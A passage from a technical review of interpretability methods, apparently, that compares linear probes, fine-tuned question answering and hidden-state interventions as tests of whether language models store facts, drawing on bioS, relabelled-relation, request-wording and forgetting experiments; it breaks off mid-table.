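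Pengmei and colleagues also used causal tracing, which estimates how much the model's output depends on each hidden state. For the same direct-answer models, the output depended most on hidden states in the first seven layers, and the dependence faded in the later layers, where the answer was easiest to read. A probe can therefore be most accurate in layers that matter relatively little to the model's output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that high accuracy in its own probes shows that a flat boundary separates the classes, but not whether the model uses the probe's direction.

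A hidden state can also contain information that the model's output doesn't reflect. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, at different stages of its training. After 1,000 steps, its output layer favoured "is" as the continuation of "The keys to the cabinet". The output layer from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, favoured "are". They call information available if a linear probe can decode it, and natively expressed if the model's own output layer favours the right answer. Their examples are about grammar, name tracking and comparing numbers rather than stored facts, but they show how a probe can decode information before the model's behaviour shows any sign of it.

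### From accuracy to bits

Percentages for different attributes are hard to compare, since 50% is a much better score with 263 employers than with 12 months. An alternative is to ask how many bits of information the probe's answers provide. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a minimum. If *M* values are equally likely and the probe is wrong with probability ε, then the information that its answers carry about the true values is at least

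log₂ *M* − *H*(ε) − ε log₂(*M* − 1),

where *H*(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). The first term is the uncertainty before the probe answers. *H*(ε) allows for not knowing whether the answer is right, and the last term allows for having to choose among all the other values when it is wrong.

There are 263 employers, so the initial uncertainty is about 8.0 bits. At 50% accuracy, *H*(ε) is 1 bit and the last term is 4.0 bits, leaving at least 3.0 bits of information. The minimum is about 0.3 bits at 10% accuracy and about 7.9 bits at 99%. The probe computes its answers from the hidden state, so the hidden state must contain at least as much information as the answers.

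The true amount may be far above the minimum. Suppose a hidden state always narrowed the employer down to two equally likely companies. The best possible probe would be right only half the time, but the state would contain 7.0 of the 8.0 bits. If instead the state identified the employer with certainty for half the people and gave no information about it for the rest, accuracy would again be about 50%, but the state would contain only about 4.0 bits on average. An accuracy score therefore doesn't distinguish partial knowledge about everybody from complete knowledge about some people.

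The calculation assumes that all values are equally likely, so it applies to whole employer names but not directly to the first-token scores, because some first tokens are more common than others.

### Did the probe learn the answers itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised the general objection that a high probing score might mean only that the probe has learned the task. If a hidden state identifies its input precisely, a powerful enough classifier with enough training examples can learn any labelling of the inputs, whether or not the model represents that labelling.

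Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task that assigns each distinct word one random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. ELMo was not trained on these labels, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

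A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of its own scored 97.3% and 92.8%. It could memorize nearly all the random labels, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. These results favor linear probes, although 71.2% on random labels is still a lot of memorization.

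Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognize there.

For planted facts, a simple reply follows from how Hewitt and Liang built their control. The best possible score on a control task is the share of test words that also occurred in the probe's training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. When the researchers split the bioS people into halves, no held-out person's full name occurs in the probe's training data, so the share is zero. Any probe, however powerful, would then score at chance on a control task. The training half contains other people called Anya, but names in bioS don't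 predict employers. Selectivity on held-out people is therefore the probe's accuracy above the baseline.

The same reply applies to the in-text probe, except for the two company attributes. The facts in a biography's earlier sentences are independent of those in later ones, so the major and the birth city can't be inferred from the text before they appear. But a successful in-text probe hasn't necessarily found a fact tied to the name, as the scores for two reworded biographies show.

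There is some dispute about what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and found that it scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. The doubt seems reasonable, since a hidden state that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up that word's label. The problem doesn't arise with held-out people, because there is no label to look up.

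How researchers assign the random labels also matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes a control task simply as one that gives random labels to inputs. If every occurrence of a word gets a new random label, even a probe with unlimited memory will score at chance on new examples, so the control will no longer detect memorization. It will still detect errors in the procedure, such as test examples leaked into the training set.

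Recent work often includes controls of this second kind. For probes of geographical knowledge, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the right answers, retrained the probe and averaged the results of ten runs. Probes that He and colleagues trained on shuffled labels stayed below 56% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained probes on an untrained version of the model, on the prompt's tokens alone, and on random numbers.

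It is important to compare against the untrained model, because a random network can produce useful features. When Alain and Bengio probed a handwritten-digit network before training it, the probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through its random layers. Natural facts that correlate with names could give a similar false impression. For held-out people in bioS, an untrained network should score at the baseline, so a higher score would mean there was an error in the experiment.

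A probe may also exploit a hidden state's position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this in probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The paper measures accuracy as the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

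Neither control would have exposed the problem with the 19.2% for birth cities. Shuffling the cities at each position would bring the score down to the baseline, so the whole difference would look like knowledge. Scoring people separately according to whether their city comes next would fix this.

### Attributes, correct answers and truth

The probes described so far predict an attribute, such as which of 263 companies employs someone. Researchers also use "linear probe" for two other measurements, which provide different evidence about whether a model has stored a fact.

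An answer-correctness probe predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), for example, a probe estimates from the hidden states how often the model's final answers will be right, and the researchers use the estimate to decide when the model should ask a teacher for help. The probe outputs only the chance of success, not the answer, and it may be very accurate because the hidden state shows that the model lacks the information it needs to answer.

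*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used these probes on the OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public. Ye and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about material they had found in that text and compared them with questions about later events. For material that appeared exactly once, the probes scored 84%, while the models answered 54% of the questions correctly. They conclude that the models encode rare facts but fail to express them.

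The difference between the probe's score and the model's accuracy is not an amount of hidden knowledge, because the two measure different things. A probe could identify nearly all the questions the model gets wrong even if the model had never stored the facts. The base rate also matters. The smallest model answered 75.5% of the questions about academic material correctly, so always predicting "correct" would be right equally often. The probe scored 80.2% on those questions. An attribute probe that recovered the answers would be much stronger evidence that the model had stored the facts.

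A general truth probe predicts whether a statement is true. Researchers can train it on ordinary true and false statements that include none of the planted facts. They can then give the model "Anya Briar Forger works at Meta Platforms" and the same sentence with another employer chosen at random. Someone who had never read the biographies would find the two equally plausible. If researchers test many people this way and the probe rates the true sentence higher for clearly more than half of them, the model must have stored something about those people.

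This probe has the advantage of needing no examples from bioS. But a low score is hard to interpret, because the probe may have learned a pattern that separates true from false statements about familiar subjects but does not work for invented people. Success also shows less about each person, since choosing correctly between two employers provides at most one bit, while picking the right one out of 263 takes 8.0 bits.

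## How far the two tests agree

Linear probes and fine-tuned question answering largely agree on the bioS datasets. Allen-Zhu and Li ran both tests on models trained on the basic data and on fifteen augmented versions of it. The accuracy of the name-only probe, whose only input is a person's name, closely tracked question-answering accuracy. It is less certain how far the two tests agree on other data or on single facts.

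### The correlation and its explanation

The augmented versions reword the biographies, shuffle the sentences or repeat the full name, alone or in combination. Allen-Zhu and Li chart the accuracies for each attribute and call the correlation close, but give no coefficient. The probe results for the Llama-written bioR biographies closely match those for bioS, so the pattern doesn't depend on the fixed templates.

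Their explanation is that both tests depend on whether the model has tied the fact to the name. Take the question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" If the model's hidden state at her name already contains the employer, fine-tuning only has to teach the model to output that part of the state when asked about an employer. The same rule works for everyone, so a model that learns it from 50,000 people can apply it to the other 50,000. If the model has tied the employer to the earlier facts in the biography instead, no general rule fits the training answers, and the model has to memorize them one by one.

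The name-only probe tests for a similar rule, a single set of weights that predicts the employer from the hidden state after anyone's name. It should therefore succeed and fail under the same conditions as fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li describe three conditions as equivalent: the pretraining text is augmented, the model stores an attribute almost entirely on the name, and fine-tuning can extract that attribute.

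The evidence that the two tests are equivalent is weaker than this suggests. All sixteen datasets have the same six attributes, and the probing experiments on them use the same model. Only the augmentation varies, and it raises both scores. Two quantities that depend on a third will correlate even if neither affects the other, as shoe size and vocabulary do in children because both increase with age. The correlation is good evidence that a name-only probe can predict whether fine-tuning will work on data like bioS, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of data.

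Average scores also don't show whether the two tests succeed on the same people. Suppose the probe is right about a share *p* of held-out people and the fine-tuned model about a share *q*. The share for whom both are right can then be anywhere between

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*).

If both tests score 95%, they are both right about at least 90% of people, but if both score 50%, they might be right about the same half or opposite halves. Similar averages are therefore the strongest evidence that the tests agree on individual people for heavily augmented datasets and those where both tests fail. They are the weakest evidence for partly augmented datasets, where it would be most useful to know whether one test can replace the other.

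### Adding well-documented people

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li changed both scores without changing the text about the people being tested. They pretrained a model on biographies of two groups of 100,000 people, with different names in each group. Each person in the first group had one shuffled biography, and each person in the second had five reworded and shuffled biographies. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the second group and asked it about the first.

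Accuracy on the original people was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% without the added people in the pretraining text. With bioR biographies, again one for each original person and five for each added person, including the added people raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%. Fine-tuning the model on questions about half of the original people and testing it on the other half gave almost the same results.

The in-text probe could also predict the original people's attributes from earlier points in their biographies, and the name-only probe became more accurate. A fact can therefore become both extractable and linearly readable even if the pretraining text states it only once. The model seems to have learned from the added people to attach facts to names, and to have stored the original people's facts the same way.

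The added text has to be similar to the text about the original people to help much. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead took half of the training text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved, but it still did poorly on questions about the biographies. Added biographies helped less when their format differed, for example when the original people's sentences were in a fixed order and the added people's were shuffled. When both groups had bioR biographies that used the full name throughout, accuracy reached 82.2%.

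This is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than the correlation across augmentations, because the original people's text is the same in both conditions. It still doesn't show that linear readability causes extraction, since the added biographies might have improved each separately. A more direct test would replace the part of the hidden state that encodes one employer with the part that encodes another, and check whether the fine-tuned model's answer changes to match.

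### A model that reads in both directions

GPT-2 predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the order of the facts in a biography matters a lot. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a model similar to BERT, which can use the tokens on both sides of each token. Its training selects 15% of the words at random, hides most of them, and requires the model to restore all the selected words. To ask this model a question, Allen-Zhu and Li added a row of blanks as long as the answer and required it to fill in every blank correctly.

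The accuracies of the name-only probe and of question answering again correlated strongly. The model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, although it had trained for almost twice as many steps as the GPT-2 model. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the model learns to fill a blank from the words most closely related to it, often the ones right beside it. In "Bellevue, WA", the city and the state each help the model fill in the other, so it can do well in training without linking either to the person's name. The month, day and year of a birth date are independent of one another, and many majors are single words, so for these attributes the name is a more useful clue.

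This adds to the GPT-2 results by showing that the two tests agree on which attributes the model has tied to the name, as well as on which datasets work. The comparison is uneven for birth dates, however, because the probe has to predict only the month, while question answering requires the complete date.

### Real facts with new labels

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, looked for a similar link in ordinary language models and real facts. They studied 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent, in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each relation, they replaced each answer with a random label, usually the name of an animal. If "crab" replaced "Europe", for example, the correct answer for Paris would become "crab".

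They then fine-tuned each model on the labels of some of the places and tested it on the rest. The training examples never mention continents or how the labels were chosen. A model trained to match Paris with the crab can give the right label for Munich only by using information it already has about which places belong together.

The prompts present the labels as emblems in an invented novel, so the model learns nothing false about the real Paris. Each training fact appears in four wordings, and the test uses a fifth. After 20 passes through the examples, every model gave the right label for all the places it had trained on. The generalization score is the share of held-out places for which the model ranks the right label above the relation's other labels, averaged so that every label counts equally.

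Mehri and Schütze measured linear readability before any of this fine-tuning. Their probe reads the hidden state at the end of the place's name, in the prompt "Paris is located in", and predicts the original answer, Europe. Some relations have as few as 25 training examples, far fewer than the number of entries in a hidden state, so a probe on the full state could easily overfit. They therefore reduce each hidden state *h* to 16 numbers:

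*z*ₖ = *v*ₖ · (*h* − *μ*) / *σ*ₖ, for *k* = 1 to 16.

Here *μ* is the average hidden state, *v*₁ is the direction in which the states vary most, *v*₂ is the direction in which they vary most after that, and so on. Dividing by *σ*ₖ, the standard deviation along *v*ₖ, puts the 16 numbers on the same scale. The probe is a softmax classifier on these numbers. Each prediction about a place comes from a probe trained only on other places. The readability score is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The score does not use the places held out from fine-tuning.

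Across the 70 relations, the correlation between readability before fine-tuning and generalization after it was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. Differences in readability therefore account for about 76% to 85% of the variation in generalization between relations.

A relation might score high on both measures for a simpler reason, such as having few possible answers. Mehri and Schütze checked this with partial correlations, which estimate how strongly two quantities would correlate if a third were held constant. For readability *L*, generalization *G* and recall *R*, the partial correlation is

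(*r*(*LG*) − *r*(*LR*) *r*(*GR*)) / √((1 − *r*(*LR*)²)(1 − *r*(*GR*)²)).

Recall measures how accurately the original model completes the original statement, such as "Paris is located in", when it chooses among the relation's possible answers.

| Correlation with generalization | Held constant | Range over the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
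| Linear readability | Number of possible answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Linear readability | Number of training examples | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Linear readability | Frequency of the names in a large text collection | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Linear readability | All four | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | Linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Recall predicts generalization less well than readability does, and part of its correlation with generalization arises because the relations a model recalls well also tend to be linearly readable. How much recall predicts beyond that is uncertain. When Mehri and Schütze held readability constant and correlated the relations' ranks instead of their scores, the confidence interval for recall excluded zero in only eight of the 11 models. This comparison may understate how well recall predicts generalization, though, because they measured recall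 with only one wording for each relation.

The choice of labels made little difference. On one of the smaller models, new random assignments of the animal names gave correlations of 0.92 and 0.93, and replacing the animals with thirteen other categories of words kept the correlation between 0.91 and 0.93.

Mehri and Schütze also examined 37,571 wrong answers on held-out items, translating each wrong label back into the answer it stood for. If the zebra stands for Asia, for example, a model that gives Munich the zebra has in effect put Munich in Asia. They checked whether this answer was among the probe's top three for that item, among the original model's top three, or predicted by one of several other explanations. An error that fitted more than one explanation counted partly towards each.

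The wrong answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when each model's wrong answers were shuffled among the items it got wrong. It was among the original model's top three in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The link therefore holds to some extent for single items, which the bioS averages could not show, as well as for whole relations. But most wrong answers were not among the probe's top three.

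### How the relabelled task differs from asking for the fact

The model can give Munich the right animal without ever saying that Munich is in Europe. It only has to treat Munich like the other places in Europe. Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if they support this kind of generalization and "inert" if the model can recall them but can't generalize from them in this way. The model can therefore do badly on the relabelled task for a relation even though it completes the original statements correctly.

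The correlation between readability and recall comes closer to comparing the two tests on the original facts. Applying the formula above in reverse to the midpoints of the published ranges gives a correlation of roughly 0.6. This is only an estimate, and recall here involves no fine-tuning, but 0.6 is well below 0.9. Probes and direct answers seem to agree only moderately about real facts.

The relabelled task also resembles probing more than ordinary question answering does. The probe and the fine-tuned model both learn from examples to sort places into the same groups. Only the names of the groups differ, and weights that pick out Europe would work just as well for "crab". We should therefore expect some correlation. A correlation of 0.9 is still impressive, because fine-tuning adjusts the whole network and could have relied on information that a linear probe can't read.

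Mehri and Schütze dropped two relations about spelling because the letters of a word give away the answer. Other real facts can also correlate with names, unlike most bioS attributes. These correlations would raise both readability and generalization even if the model had stored nothing about the person, and none of the four controls measures them directly.

### Probes compared with a model's own answers

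Two other papers from 2026 compare probes with answers that models give without fine-tuning on questions. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) planted beliefs in models by training them on synthetic documents, which often mention invented companies, people and products. The usual method is to train a finished chat model on the documents. They also tried grafting, their term for training the earlier, pretrained version of the model on the documents and adding the resulting change in weights to the chat model.

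Both methods installed the intended beliefs, but they also made the models more likely to treat other invented things as real, including ones the documents never mentioned. To measure this side effect, Nutter and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two completions. They also trained a linear truth probe on unrelated factual statements and applied it to statements that something exists. The table gives the average estimated probability that real things are real, minus the same average for made-up things, in percentage points.

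| Model | Qwen3-14B, answers | Qwen3-14B, probe | Llama-3.3-70B, answers | Llama-3.3-70B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 87.4 | 30.0 | 78.0 | 28.6 |
| After grafting | 69.7 | 18.6 | 66.1 | 20.7 |
| After training the chat model directly | 31.4 | 9.7 | 22.6 | 11.1 |

The answers and the probe rank the methods in the same order, but the gap between real and made-up things shrinks for different reasons in each. In the answers, made-up things gain credibility, and they gain 30 to 46 points more after direct training than after grafting. In the probe's estimates for Qwen, made-up things gain very little, rising from 45% to 48% after grafting and 50% after direct training. Real things change more, falling from 76% to 67% after grafting and 60% after direct training. Both averages move towards the middle, as they would if the probe had simply become less certain about everything.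 The probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has come to believe in the made-up things.

Ye and colleagues, whose *LUMOS* tests use models with public training text, found a less consistent relationship. Their probe reads the hidden state after a question and a proposed answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They train it on one right and one wrong answer to each question, so it is closer to a truth probe than to a forecast of whether the model will succeed. The published probe score is the average probability the probe gives to right answers. The table compares this score with the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, without worked examples in the prompt. Both are percentages, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

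| Questions | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 13B | Accuracy, 32B | Probe, 7B | Probe, 13B | Probe, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic material from the training text | 75.5 | 79.8 | 83.0 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| Web material from the training text | 70.1 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Later events, from a news quiz | 33.9 | 38.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| Later events, from Wikipedia | 32.9 | 36.4 | 43.8 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 51.1 |
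| Training-text subjects that appeared often | 86.5 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| Training-text subjects that appeared once | 53.6 | 60.9 | 68.2 | 84.3 | 82.2 | 84.3 |

Accuracy and probe scores are both much higher for material from the training text than for later events. The first four rows give twelve pairs of scores, with a rank correlation of 0.54. But the correlation is positive only because of the contrast between seen and unseen material. The rank correlation is −0.94 among the six pairs for seen material and −0.83 among the six for later events. Larger models answer more questions correctly, but their probe scores mostly fall. Six pairs is very few, but the reversal shows how one large contrast between conditions can make two measures seem to agree more than they do. The same could be true of the bioS datasets, where augmentation provides the contrast.

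Ye and colleagues compare the ranks of the conditions instead of the absolute scores, and conclude that larger models are better at expressing the facts they encode. The results for subjects that appeared once fit this conclusion, since the probe score is the same in the 7B and 32B models while accuracy rises by almost 15 points. The results for subjects that appeared often fit it less well, because the gap closes partly through a 10-point fall in the probe score, which better expression of the same knowledge would not explain. The probe score is also hard to compare across models because it averages only over right answers, so a probe that gave high probabilities to every answer, right or wrong, would score well.

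## Facts that are stored but that question answering misses

The clearest example is the basic bioS dataset, which has one fixed-order biography per person. Cued recall and the in-text probe both recover a person's employer almost every time, but fine-tuned question answering misses most facts about held-out people. A tester who relied only on the questions would conclude that the model had learned almost nothing about those people.

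### The biography as a cue

The in-text probe has the preceding biography to work from, while a question supplies only the name, so comparing their results does not show that probing finds facts that question answering cannot.

| Input | Reading the hidden state | Reading the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Biography up to the employer's name | In-text probe succeeds | Cued recall succeeds |
| Person's name without the biography | Name-only probe fails | Fine-tuned question answering fails |

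The probe and the output agree when they are given the same input. Question answering misses facts that the weights contain, but the name-only probe misses them too, and cued recall finds them without a probe. To show that a probe can find something the output misses, researchers would have to give both the same text.

### One wording works and another fails

Much smaller changes to the input can also stop a model from producing a fact it has stored. Jang and colleagues invented 2,000 country-capital pairs and trained Pythia-410M, a pretrained model with 410 million parameters, on them in two stages. In the first stage, they trained one copy of the model on 1,000 of the pairs, written only as statements such as "The capital of A is B." They trained another copy on the same amount of text, but with the same pairs written in five forms: the statement, a short entry ("Capital of A: B"), a question,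 a dialogue and an instruction.

In the second stage, both copies trained on the same text about the other 1,000 pairs. Each pair appeared about eleven times, only in statements scattered through Wikipedia articles. Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of these new facts in various wordings and averaged the results over eight runs. The table gives the percentage of capitals that each copy produced correctly.

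| Request form | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| - Capital of X is | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |

The copy that had seen only statements correctly completed nearly every statement but no list entries. It had learned the facts as well as the other copy, since both gave the right capital about the same probability after a statement. Training it four times as long on the new facts left its score on the list entry at zero. The difference between the copies must come from the first stage of training, which contained none of these facts.

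Jang and colleagues found that the last few words before the answer mattered most. Changing the colon in the list entry to "is" raised the score from 0% to 94.8%. Across sixteen wordings, accuracy averaged 2% when only the final word matched the training statement and 97% when the final four did. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made almost no difference.

The first stage seems to have taught the model how to respond to a wording, largely independent of the facts. When the researchers paired every country in the first stage with some other country's capital, the model still learned to complete 63.9% of the later list entries correctly. When it practised on currencies instead of capitals, it completed 90.0%. But the skill did not extend far beyond the practised wordings. The copy with five forms had practised something very close to the list entry, which is the short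 entry with a dash in front, yet it still did poorly on "X's capital is", which resembles none of the five.

Other pretrained models differ in how much of this practice they already have. Without the extra request forms, Llama-3.2-1B completed 4.8% of the list entries and Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 60.3%. Large commercial models have seen far more lists and questions, so they would probably fail less often on such common forms.

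Fine-tuned question answering partly remedies this problem, because fine-tuning on questions about some people teaches the model how the tester will ask about the others. In a similar variant of the experiment, Jang and colleagues wrote 5% of the new facts in all five forms, and the model completed 38.1% of list entries for facts it had seen only as statements. When they wrote 20% of the facts in all five forms, it completed 74.4%. Fine-tuning helps less if the tester then asks in a different wording, and a tester who uses a single wording without any fine-tuning gets none of this benefit.

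### What swapping a hidden state can show

Jang and colleagues located the failure by swapping hidden states. They ran "The capital of X is" through the model and saved the hidden state of the last token at an early layer. Then they ran the list entry, which normally fails, replaced its last token's state with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there. With the swap at the fourth of 24 layers, the model produced 96.3% of the capitals that it could complete in a statement, up from none. Swapping in the other direction, from a list entry into a statement, lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

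A control experiment tested whether the saved state had itself supplied the capital. It used states saved from statements about other countries, which could not contain the capital, and accuracy was still 95.1%. States saved from sentences about currencies gave 94.6%, while a random state of the same size gave 0%. The capital must therefore have come from the model's weights, by way of the country's name in the list entry. The swapped state determined only whether the model retrieved it.

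Much of the effect came from a single direction. Jang and colleagues computed it by subtracting the hidden state after "The value of X:" from the one after "The value of X is" and averaging the difference over many countries. Neither prompt mentions capitals. Adding this difference to the state at the end of a list entry recovered 92.1% of the capitals.

A probe could not have established this, because it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A probe on the last token of the list entry might well have failed along with the output, suggesting that the model had not stored the capital. The swap can show that a state causes a success or a failure because it is an intervention, in which researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on its output.

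A successful intervention on a hidden state doesn't show that anything is linearly readable there. Swapping in a state saved from a sentence about another country makes the model give the right capital, but no probe could read that capital from the state. A hidden state can therefore control whether the model retrieves a fact without containing the fact.

Replacing the state at the last token of the country's name had no effect at any layer Jang and colleagues tried. The replacement came from a statement that the model completes correctly, so the error in the list entry evidently did not come from how the model processed the name. This doesn't show whether the state at the name contains the capital. A probe trained only on that state could test this, but they did not train one.

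The researchers also trained the model on the same statements about the new facts while shifting the hidden state before each answer towards the state that another request form produces. After training, with no further shifts, accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3% instead of 2.4%. Shifts of the same size in random directions gave 10.0%. Random shifts helped more in Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2%, while targeted shifts raised it to 99.3%. So two models can learn the same facts from the same sentences but differ in which requests they answer with those facts.

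### Facts that disappear during later training

Further fine-tuning can also make a model fail questions that it previously answered correctly. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people with the same six attributes as in bioS. They fine-tuned it on questions about these people, then on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within 150 steps of the second round of fine-tuning, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

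To find out whether the old facts were gone, the researchers saved copies of the model at many points in its new training. They fine-tuned each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered almost completely, and the recovered score was still 96% at the end of the new training. As in the bioS tests, the practice half could not have supplied the answers to the test half, so the facts must still have been in the weights. The 10% score required only the first token of an answer to be right, while the recovered scores required an exact match, so the comparison understates the recovery.

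Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps most of its knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to a task. They report that the first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that those steps were undoing it. Freezing the lowest layers during the new training left accuracy on the old questions at 44% instead of 11%, while the other methods tested reached at most 22%.

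The procedure that recovered the facts is itself fine-tuned question answering. The same model could score 10% on the old questions if tested straight away, or nearly 100% if first fine-tuned again on some of them. A score that relies on an earlier round of fine-tuning therefore doesn't establish which facts the model still stores.

### A collapse that reverses without practice

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model recovered the old facts when it trained on similar questions. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a model recovers old facts while training only on new ones. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two lists, A and B. A small transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models) first learned facts about roughly 2,000 people whose answers all came from list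 A and another 2,000 whose answers came from list B. It then trained on 500 new people, all with answers from list B.

Recall of the list-A facts quickly collapsed to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. The recovery happened even though the list-A people never appeared in training again. The pattern was clearer when the network also had feed-forward layers, which are standard in language models. Recall in that version fell to 53%, returned to 93%, and was down to 75% after 1,000 steps. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly without a collapse.

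To explain this, Palit and colleagues looked at the hidden state from which the model predicts the answer, and split its movement since the start of the new training into two parts:

*h*(*t*) = *h*(0) + *m*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

Here *m*, called the common shift, is the average movement over all the list-A people for the same attribute, and *e* is what remains for each person. The common shift grew quickly, peaked around the bottom of the collapse, and then shrank, while *e* mostly kept growing.

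Early in the new training, the quickest way for the model to improve is to learn that answers now come from list B. What it learns about the new people also affects similar prompts about the old ones, so the hidden states for the old people all shift in the same direction, which favors list B. When recall was lowest, the model recalled only 12% of the list-A facts, but for 86% of the list-A facts the right answer still ranked first among the answers in list A. When the model failed to recall one of these facts, it was because an answer from list B ranked higher.

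Because the output layer is linear, the common shift in the hidden states changes the token scores in the same way for everyone. The researchers then removed this effect by subtracting the average change, which eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the version with feed-forward layers, this raised recall at the bottom of the collapse from 53% to 99%. Keeping the common shift and discarding the individual changes produced a shallower collapse, so the individual changes evidently contributed to some of the recall failures.

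Recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed size. When the common part is large, it leaves less room for the information that distinguishes one person from another. This does little harm at first, because the model doesn't yet know the new people's individual answers. Once it has learned them, the common part interferes with recalling them, and further training reduces it for old and new people alike. In a simplified two-layer network, Palit and colleagues found that recall never recovered without normalization. The individual changes do not reverse in this way, so the slow decline is a real loss of stored facts.

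### Whether a probe would notice

Both papers examine hidden states during the collapse, but neither team trained a linear probe for the old facts at that stage. Zheng and colleagues measured how far and in which direction the states moved, and Palit and colleagues separated and removed the common shift. We can still partly work out what a probe would find.

If every hidden state shifts by the same vector *m*, a linear probe's scores, *Wh* + *b*, change by *Wm*. Replacing the constants *b* with *b* − *Wm* restores the original predictions. A probe trained before the new facts arrived and then left unchanged could therefore fail during the collapse, just as the model's output does. A new probe trained at the bottom of the collapse could learn the corrected constants from the people in its training half and apply them to the held-out people.

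Palit and colleagues' subtraction is a readout of this kind. It applies the model's output weights, adds a constant for each possible answer, and recovers nearly all the list-A facts. These facts were therefore linearly readable at the lowest point of the collapse, at least from the state just before the answer in a sentence that names the person and the attribute. The subtraction used scores from before the new training. A tester examining an unfamiliar model would not have those scores, but could estimate the constants by training a new probe on labelled examples.

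This would be a real case of a probe finding what the output misses, since both would receive the same text. We would learn less from it about fine-tuned question answering, because Zheng and colleagues' recoveries suggest that training on some of the people can also correct a common shift.

### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters. The old facts were 422 real ones from a standard collection, most of which the model had already learned. The new facts were about either invented people, with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or real products and their manufacturers.

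The prompts for the old facts varied too much for the researchers to average the hidden states, so they edited the weights. For each of 112 weight matrices, they computed the change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its largest single component:

*W*(*t*) → *W*(*t*) − *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ.

The change moves the matrix's output most in the direction *u*₁, *v*₁ is the input that produces this movement, and *σ*₁ is the size of the movement. The removed component typically made up about 15% of the squared size of the change. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts. All figures in the table are percentages of facts recalled.

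| New facts | Training steps | Old facts, unedited | Old facts, edited | New facts, unedited | New facts, edited |
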